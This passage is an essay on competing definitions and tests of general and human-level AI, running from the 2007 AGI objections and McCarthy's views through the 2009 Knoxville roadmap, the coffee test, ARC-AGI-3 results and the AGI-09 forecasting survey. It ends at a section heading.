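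Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything important they do and could also take on useful tasks they cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. This has the advantage of putting learning first, but it does not settle the argument about breadth, because someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

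LeCun and Hassabis were not arguing about how good existing machines were. A month later, both said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis described the systems of the time as "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

### The objections of 2007

Wang and Goertzel had discussed LeCun's objection in their introduction to the 2006 workshop papers. They addressed eight common doubts about AGI: that it was impossible, that general intelligence did not exist, that specialised systems worked better, that existing AI already included AGI, that it was too early to work on AGI, that AGI was hype, that the research was not fruitful, and that AGI was dangerous.

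They replied to the claim that general intelligence does not exist by saying that an AGI needs only the potential to solve any problem, given proper experience. This answers critics who take "general" to mean "able to do everything", but not Baum, who doubts that any amount of experience would help people in a domain without a structure they can exploit. It would have been easier to defend the more modest claim that a system can learn to solve many new kinds of problem.

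The objection that specialised systems work better is often true, and Wang accepts it for any problem that already has an efficient algorithm. McCarthy partly accepted it too. His essay on human-level AI describes an ideal general reasoning program that would take advice letting it run at a fixed fraction of a specialised program's speed, such as a twentieth. Though slower, it would still be useful where no specialised program existed.

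Goldfeder and colleagues give a stronger form of the objection, arguing that a system with finite energy does better by concentrating on a few tasks, since spreading its energy over infinitely many leaves almost none for each. Their argument leaves out what tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten tasks needs ten units of effort, five of which go on learning to read English. Ten separate systems need 100 units, while one system that learns English once needs 55. This kind of saving can be large in practice, since a single language model now does the translating, summarising and question answering that once required separate programs.

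Critics who said AGI was already part of AI were partly right, since researchers such as Nilsson, Minsky and McCarthy did keep the old goal alive inside the field. The AGI group argued in response that separately built abilities do not fit together into a whole. That was plausible in 2007, but it looks weaker now, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, began in 2017 as a system for translation, a typical narrow problem. Pennachin and Goertzel did allow that AGI might arrive "by methods totally unrelated to those described here".

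The charge of hype was partly unfair to the early group. Pennachin and Goertzel called researchers' hunches about their own projects "highly chancy" and told readers that many of the book's contributors must be seriously wrong. But in the 2007 preface, Goertzel announced that the "AGI Winter" was thawing and expected dramatic progress within two or three years. The charge came back when much more money was at stake. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, March 2025) reported that many researchers regarded company leaders' claims about imminent AGI as marketing. A company can exaggerate how close it is to a sensible goal, so hype is a reason to distrust forecasts but little reason to reject the concept.

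The other four doubts have less to do with where the line between narrow and general falls. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that people treated AGI like a perpetual motion machine, although no known law of physics rules AGI out. The doubts about timing and fruitfulness have mixed support, since broad systems arrived within two decades but owed little to the group's own designs. The 2006 workshop addressed the doubt about danger with a panel on how to ensure responsible AGI. In his guide, Wang reports that most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit people, and argues that solving the remaining problems requires faster research. That conclusion does not follow for anyone who thinks the capabilities will arrive before the solutions.

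### McCarthy's view from the mainstream

McCarthy shared the AGI group's goal but belonged to the field's establishment. In a short manifesto in *AI Magazine* in 2005, he named human-level AI as the long-term goal. He said that nobody could yet define it directly, but that researchers could name human abilities the best programs still lacked. His two examples were playing Go at master level and learning science from the Internet.

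McCarthy's essay on human-level AI helps explain why he could pursue a goal he could not define. He thought common sense depends on approximate concepts. For example, nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, yet it is certain that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed it in 1953. McCarthy considered it a waste of time to look for a precise definition of such a concept, and expected different attempts to give different results. If human-level AI is an approximate concept, we can be sure that Deep Blue did not achieve it even if we don't know exactly what would.

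McCarthy's contrast between bounded and common-sense situations also explains narrowness more clearly than a list of subjects does. Deep Blue worked in a bounded situation because its designers had decided beforehand that only the position and the rules mattered. Watson's clues could be about anything, but its designers had fixed what counted as a clue or an answer. Neither system had to decide for itself what was relevant, which McCarthy thought a human-level machine must do. Cyc's facts were meant for common-sense situations, but a system can have the facts and still be unable to identify the relevant ones.

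McCarthy also wanted machines to have "elaboration tolerance", the ability to take in further facts without starting again. Someone working out a building's height by timing a falling barometer adjusts the plan if they learn that the stopwatch is inaccurate. McCarthy tested the idea on an old puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat, and discussed about 25 variations of it. A program that has to be rewritten for each variation fails the test, even if it solves the original puzzle.

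Machines have since done both things on McCarthy's 2005 list. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, and almost everyone still called it narrow. Language models learned much of their science from text on the Internet, and people still argue over whether they are general. McCarthy had offered the two abilities as examples of what was missing, not as a definition, so he was not exactly wrong. Learning science from unsorted text changed more minds about AI than winning at Go did, probably because it was much closer to his open situation, while Go turned out to be a bounded problem like chess.

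### What the label did

The distinction between narrow and general AI was also a claim about who was doing real AI. Wang writes that many AGI researchers added the "G" to separate themselves from work that had "co-opted" the name of AI. Pennachin and Goertzel declared that AGI was "properly the primary focus" of AI research. In a 2006 paper, Wang complained that the mainstream's domain-specific work was not what AI should be.

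Sociologists call this kind of activity boundary-work. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), Thomas Gieryn described how scientists win authority and resources by contrasting their work with something they present as lesser. One of his cases is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed the practical usefulness of science when contrasting it with religion, and its pure theoretical interest when contrasting it with engineering. The AGI group's contrast shifted similarly, as it faulted Deep Blue for covering too little and Cyc, which covered a great deal, for lacking autonomy.

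This does not make the distinction false. Deep Blue could only play chess, and a small group with little money needed a way to find its members. But "narrow" carries a judgement that "specialised" does not, and few researchers would have chosen the word for themselves, which helps explain Joanna Bryson's complaint that "AGI" was a pejorative. Some established figures were even ruder about their own field. The description of the 2007 book quotes Marvin Minsky as saying that AI had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

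The group later lost control of the label. Wang complains that as large companies adopted "AGI", many people came to treat it as another word for large language models and no longer knew that it had other meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop using AGI as their main goal. One of their worries is "generality debt", in which people put off deciding what they want a system to do because it is promised to do everything. By 2025, a label that had helped outsiders question the field's priorities in 2007 could help powerful companies avoid questions about their own.

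### Language models

Language models do better on the test by which Watson was judged narrow. Someone who wants a language model to answer questions about insurance can give it the documents and explain the job in plain English, much as they would train a new employee, without changing the system itself. Language models also cover far more tasks than Watson did. They therefore do well on breadth and transfer, at least for work with text, and the dispute is now about learning and autonomy.

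In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AI had reached general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their commentary at length and carries replies from philosophers. Chen and his colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say that people can recognise clear cases without one, for example that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

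Chen and his colleagues argue mainly from fairness. They say we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, and credit them with general intelligence on weaker evidence than language models have already provided. This assumes that people are generally intelligent. LeCun had denied that on a podcast two months earlier, but Chen and his colleagues set the view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

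The philosopher Tim Maudlin answered that behaviour alone is not enough to establish intelligence. A gigantic table listing a good reply to every possible message would produce perfect conversation, but nobody would think the table intelligent. Maudlin agrees that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but says they also use what they know about where the behaviour came from. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocer's shop, but not if the shopper knows that manufacturers have spent years making convincing imitations.

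Maudlin is right that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence. But a table of answers entered beforehand is a less convincing explanation of what language models do, since they can answer questions that nobody has asked before. A model may still have seen something very similar in training, so new problems are the best check. According to The Decoder, LeCun applied a similar standard in 2026 when he argued that language models are not intelligent because real intelligence shows itself in solving new problems without prior training.

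On autonomy, Chen and his colleagues concede that language models do not set their own goals, and that even AI agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when someone asked it a question but would count as intelligent if its answers were accurate. Will Conner replied that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in unexpected situations, and that the comparison does not show otherwise. Pennachin and Goertzel would presumably have agreed with Conner, but Mark Gubrud's earlier definition required only that a machine be able to do the work.

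Chen and his colleagues also dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of human beings, and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story noticed a tension between this argument and their definition of general intelligence, which is based on what people can do. Some of the cognitive tasks people do involve controlling their movements, so it is awkward to use a human standard while also rejecting it as biased.

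The dispute over learning is the hardest to settle. Language models need vastly more words than a child hears before it can talk. Chen and his colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. This is true of skill at chess, but if intelligence is the ability to learn, as Voss and Wang hold, the one who took a year has shown more of it. Elisa Freschi objected that the gap in data is so large that children and language models probably learn differently. That may well be so, but it counts against the models only if general intelligence has to be humanlike.

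Others doubt that a single line between narrow and general can be used to classify such systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, in patterns unlike any person's. Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), denies that AI reasons as people do and calls for better ways of measuring its abilities. A system with very uneven abilities could pass one reasonable test of generality and fail another.

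The ARC Prize, which publishes puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, has used two tests for AGI that could give different results. According to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, the first is whether a machine can learn as efficiently as a person. The second is whether nobody can find a problem that people can solve and AI cannot. Under the second test, one such problem would be enough to deny that a machine was general, however much else it could do. By the same rule in reverse, people would not be general either, because computers can solve many problems that people cannot.

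## The 2009 roadmap, which made human level a course of development

By 2009 the AGI group had a conference, a journal and several definitions of its goal, but no agreed way to measure progress toward it. That October, Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel held a workshop at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap. Twelve researchers from IBM, several universities and a few small companies and institutes wrote up the results, and *AI Magazine* published them in 2012.

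J. Storrs Hall, one of the twelve, described the meeting in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. Hall thought the main problem was that nobody really knew how intelligence works, or whether it comes from a few powerful principles or "a huge kludge of random techniques". The participants therefore started from tasks, looking for ones that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded narrow program could. They considered the classic example, the Turing test, too high a bar. They also thought it tested the wrong thing, because the machine has to fool a judge as well as be intelligent.

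### A goal in place of a measure

Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's goal of machines that can learn the jobs people do for pay. They considered human intelligence too varied for anyone to build a comprehensive, fine-grained measuring system for AGI, and thought a "pragmatic, high-level goal" was the best they could agree on. They also thought that, technical problems aside, the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for comparing results.

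Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, drew a similar lesson from the testing of people, where much effort had produced no universally accepted measure. People also tend to favour tests on which they expect to do well, and AGI researchers would be tempted to do the same. Rohrer therefore suggested choosing several benchmarks that were each useful to many researchers. Even a sensible-looking benchmark, such as one based on maximising reward, can mislead. Rats sometimes outperform people at weighing risk against reward, so a machine with a rodent's intelligence might score higher than one with a human's.

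Rohrer wanted a numerical score that worked for both crude and advanced systems. Each team could then work on whatever would raise its score most, and nobody would have to agree on a roadmap. The Knoxville group produced a roadmap but no score.

### Childhood as a map

A roadmap normally runs from a known starting point to a known destination. The workshop had neither, because AGI projects began from very different assumptions and their builders disagreed about the goal. For its roadmap, the group settled on a child's development from birth to adulthood, and drew it as a square with a theory of development along each of two sides.

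The vertical side follows the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into four stages. Until about two, infants learn to perceive, grasp, crawl and search for hidden objects. From two to six, they can represent things in words, memories and drawings but cannot yet coordinate these logically. From six to adolescence, they learn to reason about classes and numbers. After that, they can use deductive logic and think about hypothetical events.

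The horizontal side follows Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who emphasised the part other people play in development. Adams and colleagues marked it with three of his ideas. *Internalisation* is how children who think aloud learn to think silently. The *zone of proximal development* is what a child can do with help but not yet alone. *Tools of intellectual adaptation* are the books, calculators and traditions that children inherit from their culture. Full human-level intelligence is in the top right-hand corner, where both sides end.

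On this map, the five-year-old who cannot play chess is in Piaget's second stage, with two more to come. The map also gives a new answer to which human is the standard, because it uses people of every age in turn. A machine that matched a toddler would have reached an early milestone, but it would reach human level only when it matched an adult. Rohrer discussed a similar idea, "cognitive age", as a way to replace the Turing test's single pass mark with a scale.

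The horizontal side works less well because Vygotsky's ideas, unlike Piaget's stages, do not follow one another by age. Children of any age can do some things only with help, and a two-year-old with a picture book is already using a cultural tool, so it is unclear what a machine would have to do to move from left to right.

The vertical side assumes an order that machines need not follow. Adams and colleagues saw part of this problem and refused to put abilities in order, because some projects began with perception and movement and others with language and logic, and any order would have favoured one approach. But Piaget's stages are themselves an order. A teenager who can reason about hypothetical events learned to pick up a cup long before, whereas a language model can do such reasoning without ever having had a hand. One of the model's abilities therefore puts it near the top of the map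 and another below the bottom. The map still shows what human level is, but it can't be used to measure how far such a machine is from reaching it.

### Requirements for tests and machines

The roadmap took its technical standards from another paper. Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, listed eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents that they considered important for human-level intelligence. With small changes by Adams and colleagues, they are:

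- The environment is complex, with varied objects that interact and have an internal structure.
- The environment changes and is open, so the agent cannot rely on a fixed library of objects and events.
- Patterns that matter to the task occur on several time scales.
- Other agents affect how well the agent does.
- Tasks can be complex, varied and new.
- The agent, its environment and its tasks interact in complex but limited ways.
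- The agent has limited computing resources.
- The agent exists continuously for a long time.

Chess has some of these characteristics. There is an opponent, and patterns matter over both the next two moves and the next forty. But the pieces never change, the task is always the same, and a program can start each game afresh. According to the roadmap, the full list should rule out most narrow approaches from the start.

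Laird and Wray used these characteristics to derive twelve requirements for a cognitive architecture, a fixed design of memory, learning and control meant to support many mental abilities. Seven concern knowledge. For example, the system must hold beliefs that do not depend on what it currently perceives, so that a household robot can remember the milk after the fridge door closes. It must also have knowledge about its own thinking. The other five require the system to take on new tasks without reprogramming, use symbols, think for a short or an unlimited time, learn in many different ways, and learn bit by bit while it operates.

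In the original list, the system had a fixed structure for all tasks. Adams and colleagues replaced this with the condition about reprogramming because they wanted to let a system change its own structure dramatically as it grew, as long as the programmer did not make the changes.

Several of these requirements fit poorly with Nilsson's pragmatic goal, because they concern how a machine works inside, while his goal concerns what it can do. A machine might do every job on Nilsson's list without having anything its builders could identify as a symbol system, and it is hard to see why that should count against it. Rohrer wanted a benchmark to measure performance alone, so that it would not favour any one school of AI.

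### The scenarios

A task's requirements depend on its setting. Teams that had built driverless cars for a desert race had to rethink much of the problem when the next competition took place in a city. Adams and colleagues therefore defined *scenarios*, each combining tasks with an environment and assumptions about how the machine interacts with it.

They announce seven scenarios but describe six under separate headings. The preschool scenario has a robot version and a virtual version, which their examples of tasks list separately, so the seventh is probably one of these. Four of the six follow a child's education:

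- In the *preschool*, a robot or virtual agent learns at stations with blocks, balls and a circle of chairs for conversation. In one task, Ben moves a ball to another box while Sam is out of the room, and the machine has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.
- In *reading comprehension*, the machine works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the children's own tests. It starts with picture books and ends by judging an author's purpose and fairness.
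- In *story or scene comprehension*, it turns a story into something like a film sequence, or describes a film in words.
- In *school learning*, it attends a real high-school class as a figure on a big screen. Hidden staff may recognise speech and gestures for it, but it must make progress in the subject and deal with its classmates. Researchers might also measure whether the human students learn more or less with it there.

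The other two scenarios, video games and coffee, are the ones whose rules do most to prevent cheating.

### Learning any video game

The aim of the video-game scenario is to learn a wide range of games, not to play any particular one at human level. Some of the games must be unknown to the system's developers until the competition. The system receives the same video and audio as a human player and acts only through the game controls, with no access to the game's code or internal state.

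Nobody explains the game to the system, which presses buttons, watches what happens, and receives the game's score as a signal of pleasure or pain. The examiners record how well it does against a built-in opponent or storyline, and how long it takes to learn. The games could range from Pong, which the roadmap described as possibly too hard to start with, to three-dimensional games such as Half-Life.

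These rules rule out the usual shortcuts. A programmer cannot write a specialised player for a game that nobody on the team has seen, and the system cannot read the ball's position from the computer's memory. The system must also plan ahead, because a move may earn points only much later, and it must then work out which of its many earlier moves earned them.

But Adams and colleagues do not specify how many games a system in this scenario has to learn, how quickly it has to learn them, or how its scores should compare with a person's. An examiner would have to settle all three before drawing any conclusion about human-level intelligence from a result.

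### Coffee in a stranger's house

The coffee test began with a 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, said that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes his reasons. Wozniak thought that making coffee draws on ten or twenty years of a person's life, and that a machine would have to learn such things because nobody could program them. The post argues that a task can be complex and still be programmable, as with Deep Blue, which did not spend a lifetime learning chess because its programmers did the learning for it.

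Hall turned the remark into a test and proposed it at Knoxville. The examiners put a robot at the front door of an ordinary house or flat. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of AI. The robot must ring or knock, explain why it has come, and wait for an invitation to enter. It then has to find the kitchen and the coffee-making equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

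Adams and colleagues add some smaller tasks. The robot must not bump into people, furniture or pets. It must respond properly if it has come to the wrong house, if nobody is home, or if the householder does not want it inside. It should also be able to work out that a drip coffee pot works without its lid but a percolator does not.

Researchers can work on each of these abilities in a separate narrow project, where they define the problem and arrange the setting beforehand. But in a stranger's kitchen, the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". The test is therefore a physical version of what McCarthy called the common sense informatic situation, in which nobody has decided in advance which facts matter.

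Hall argued that cheating would be uneconomical, not that it was impossible. A robot could carry a database of every coffee maker ever sold, and the Foresight Institute concedes in its account of the meeting that programmers could write most of the necessary skills by hand. But in Hall's view, kitchens vary so much that nobody could afford to program the movements for each one, and anyone who just wanted coffee from a robot would build a coffee maker into it. The only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar household chore. The 2012 rules also require "local" supplies and equipment, a word missing from Hall's first version, so they seem to rule out the built-in coffee maker.

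The human standard is a ten-year-old child, who Hall guessed could make coffee in the vast majority of houses after a week of watching and practising in various homes. A five-year-old might fail, and many adults who drink only tea might also need the week of practice.

Hall originally called the coffee test a *pons asinorum*, a first hurdle that separates beginners from those who can go further. By 2012 it was being called the equivalent of a Turing test for machines with bodies. Passing a first hurdle shows that a robot is ready for harder things, whereas Turing meant his test to replace the question of whether a machine can think. Hall's claim is easier to defend because, as Foresight Institute points out, a cleaner's job, one of the many in Nilsson's test, already includes everything the coffee test requires.

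### Fourteen areas and a rule for progress

Adams and colleagues listed 14 areas of human competence, divided into 73 subareas, to keep test designers from choosing only tasks that suited their own environments. They also suggested a rough scale on which a system has made "interesting" progress if it does well, in several scenarios, on tasks covering 25% of the areas. At 50% the progress is very substantial, and at 90% the system is almost at human level.

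Suppose an assistant can see, hear and converse well but has no body. The last column of the table contains invented results.

| Area | Subareas | Subareas the assistant manages |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 7 | 3 |
| Actuation (movement and tool use) | 4 | 0 |
| Memory | 5 | 4 |
| Attention | 4 | 3 |
| Reasoning | 6 | 5 |
| Planning | 4 | 3 |
| Learning | 5 | 3 |
| Communication | 7 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 6 | 5 |
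| Emotion | 6 | 3 |
| Motivation | 4 | 1 |
| Modelling self and others | 7 | 5 |
| Building and creation | 4 | 3 |
| Quantitative skills | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **73** | **46** |

The rule does not specify how much of an area a system must master for the area to count, and the verdict depends almost entirely on that amount.

| An area counts if the assistant manages | Areas that count | Share of the 14 | Verdict |
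|---|---|---|---|
| at least one subarea | 13 | 93% | Almost there |
| at least half the subareas | 11 | 79% | More than very substantial progress |
| at least three-quarters | 7 | 50% | Very substantial progress |
| every subarea | 0 | 0% | No progress |

If subareas count separately, the assistant gets 46 out of 73, or 63%. This score is less exact than it looks, because some abilities appear in more than one area. Sympathy and empathy, for example, come under emotion and also under modelling self and others, so a system that has them gets credit twice.

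The total also depends on the choice of areas. Physical skill, tool use and navigation together make up one of the 14 areas, so the assistant loses only about 7% of the total for being completely unable to move. It would lose far more on Nilsson's list of jobs, about half of which involve physical work. Roboticists might well have drawn up a list with five areas for movement and one for all language skills.

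Requiring good results in "several" scenarios does not solve this problem, because the chosen scenarios could be reading, stories and school, none of which needs a body. Adams and colleagues say that the tasks in each scenario must cover all the areas. But their school scenario deliberately excuses the machine from seeing, hearing and moving, so it is hard to see how that scenario could test touch.

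The roadmap called its list of competences an intuitive aid to inventing tasks rather than a rigorous method, and said that most likely neither the list nor the adapted requirements were "either necessary or sufficient". This conceded more than Laird and Wray had. They had presented their requirements as necessary and doubted only that meeting them would be enough.

A machine could reach human level without every competence on the list, since someone who has lost the sense of smell is still generally intelligent. It could also score 100% and still fall short of human level, because the roadmap names activities that its scenarios neglected, such as composing music, negotiating and carrying out a complicated rescue.

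The roadmap still offers a way to get researchers with different methods to work on the same tasks, which it presents as its main value. It argues against turning this work into a competition, because the organisers would have to decide which tasks came first, and that would attract some schools of AI and put off others.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The idea of testing a machine on games it has never seen returned in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games. It is based on a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which proposed judging general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead of how well it performs a particular task. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Like Voss and Wang, the foundation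 treats learning as central, but it also compares the speed of learning with a human's.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to discover what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and creatures with goals. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, to make it harder to prepare for them.

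The foundation divides the number of moves a person needs by the number an AI needs, and squares the result. If a person finishes a level in 10 moves and the AI takes 20, the AI scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the levels count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total, in order.

This severely penalizes slow learning. Suppose one agent finishes all five levels but always takes twice as many moves as a person, while another matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck. The agent that finished scores 25%, and the one that got stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

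Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them solved it completely. So the claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two testers solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. The human standard for each level is roughly the median number of moves among the players who finished it. Because this excludes players who gave up, the standard on a hard level is better than an average person's performance.

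ARC-AGI-3 measures learning more strictly than the Knoxville scenario, but its games are much simpler. They have no sound, and nothing moves until the player does. They require little of the skill in vision and timing that Half-Life would. A commercial game would be closer to the scenario in this respect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. But that game came out in 2004 and players have written a great deal about it, so it fails the condition that the game be new.

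In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ARC-AGI-3, 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes down between moves. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

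OpenAI had complained about this in July. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI kept its reasoning and condensed the conversation. The complaint seems fair, since a human player does not forget most of their reasoning after every move. But the standard setup treats every company's models alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

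Preserving a model's own reasoning is different from giving it reasoning that other people did. A harness that researchers built after studying three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that such a harness mostly measures the intelligence of the people who designed it.

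By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores probably come from setups that preserve a model's reasoning, since the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%, not 62.7%. Many other models were far behind. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 78.1% on the previous set of ARC puzzles in October but 5.81% on the games.

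The best models now learn these games with less trial and error than people do. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could solve the games.

The measure counts a model's moves but not the computation it uses between them, which Legg and Hutter's formula also leaves out. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while human testers cost about $13 per game tried, plus a small bonus per game completed. The measure also doesn't account for how much a model practised on similar puzzles during training. The foundation suspects that such practice inflated scores on its two earlier sets, partly because Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour names for a puzzle's numbers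 without being told which number stood for which colour.

ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The Knoxville rule supports the same conclusion for a different reason. A perfect score on these games is strong evidence of planning, reasoning and learning by experiment, but the games cover one scenario and barely test communication, emotion or social interaction.

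### What a pass at coffee would take

Two of the abilities that Hall found missing from robots in 2009, recognising speech and understanding ordinary requests, are now common in AI systems. A language model could be used to explain the visit at the door and ask how the householder takes their coffee. Pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup is a separate skill, and success at games on a screen is little evidence of it. A robot making coffee in its maker's own kitchen would also prove little, because the test requires a house the robot doesn't know.

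Hall's economic argument against cheating may also weaken over time. It assumes that a robot that only makes coffee would cost more to build than a general learner. A company that could cheaply record people making coffee in ten thousand kitchens might train a robot to do only that. Hall expected a robot that passed to be able to learn similar chores, so the examiners could check for cheating by asking it to do one it had not practised, such as feeding the cat.

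They would also have to decide how many houses to visit, which the published rules don't specify. Suppose a ten-year-old can make coffee in 90% of homes and a robot in 60%. In a test of one home, the robot would pass more often than not. If the test required success in all five of five homes, the robot would pass only 8% of the time, but the child would fail 41% of the time. With twenty homes and a pass mark of sixteen, the child would pass about 96% of the time and the robot about 5%.

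## The AGI-09 survey on when human-level AI would arrive

AGI researchers who disagreed about what human-level intelligence was could still guess when machines would reach it. In March 2009, seven months before the Knoxville workshop, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel collected guesses from 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington, DC. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, is not the Eric Baum who denied that human intelligence is general. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article, gave the main results, and a journal article followed in 2011.

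Eleven of the 21 respondents were academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others worked for companies or independent research organisations, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research.

### Four milestones and their dates

The survey used four milestones instead of a single definition of human-level AI: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (about nine years old), doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. For each, respondents gave a best guess of when it would be reached and the years by which they thought it 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% likely. In *AGI-09 Survey*, AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, treats the best guess as the 50% point, which seems right for all but one respondent.

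The respondents also gave dates on the assumption that AGI research would get $100 billion a year, though a typo changed the amount to $1 billion on some forms. The extra funding moved their predictions by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several expected so much money to slow progress.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that, without extra funding, the median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for the third-grader, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. The uncertainty was much larger than the gaps between these dates. For the Turing test, the median dates were 2020 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

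Individual guesses also varied widely. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a February blog post with the same title as the magazine article, reports that fifteen of the 21 respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, while some answered "never", especially for superhuman AI. In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, destinyland counted seven who expected Nobel-quality work from AI within twenty years. Five of them expected superhuman intelligence to come with it.

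### Disagreement over the order

The respondents agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as another milestone, but disagreed on the order of the other three. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that the experts "strongly disagree with each other" about timing and order.

Some respondents expected machines to reach the milestones in a different order from people, who learn to hold a conversation years before third grade and very rarely do Nobel-quality science. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that was good enough at science would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities" from the judge. Another thought the two required the same kinds of intelligence, but that the test also required a machine to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third respondent thought machines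 might pass the third-grade exam first, because better language processing could get them through it without making them as intelligent as a third grader.

Differences in optimism cannot explain this disagreement about the order of the milestones. Suppose all three lay on one scale of intelligence, with third-grade work at 40 points, the Turing test at 60 and Nobel-quality science at 80. Someone who expected machines to start at zero and gain four points a year would predict the milestones in 10, 15 and 20 years, and someone who expected one point a year would predict them in 40, 60 and 80. Their dates would be decades apart, but they would agree on the order.

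The respondents might still have shared a concept of human-level AI and disagreed only about engineering. Suppose they all agreed that passing the Turing test requires 50 points of skill at reasoning and 80 at imitating people, while Nobel-quality science requires 90 at reasoning and none at imitation.

| Expected progress per year | Turing test | Nobel-quality science |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 3 points, imitation 2 | 40 years | 30 years |
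| Reasoning 2 points, imitation 4 | 25 years | 45 years |

Two people could therefore agree on what each milestone requires and still put the milestones in opposite orders. This fits the suggestion by Goertzel and colleagues that several orders are possible, depending on how AI develops. But the orders can differ only because there are two scales, so this doesn't support the idea that human level is one point on one scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a similar point about three later definitions of AGI, from DeepMind, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet: "These are not three estimates of one quantity. They are three quantities."

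A simpler explanation is that the respondents had different Turing tests in mind. Some asked which version the survey meant, and the organisers told them to think of a one-hour test, because chatbots might pass a five-minute one by trickery. One respondent, whose April 2010 blog post was also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, had always assumed that the judges would understand psychiatry, brain function and AI. AI Impacts thinks Baum and his co-authors had ordinary social conversation in mind, whereas Müller and Bostrom say they assumed that the test captures all and only the intelligent behaviour of humans. Two people who both believed in a single scale could reasonably rank the test differently, first if they imagined a friendly chat and last if they imagined a panel of experts.

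The order alone therefore doesn't prove that the respondents had different concepts of human-level AI. The reasons they gave are better evidence, because several treated passing for a person as a separate skill from thinking well. Jones and Bergen's results with GPT-4.5's persona later supported that distinction.

### A small and friendly sample

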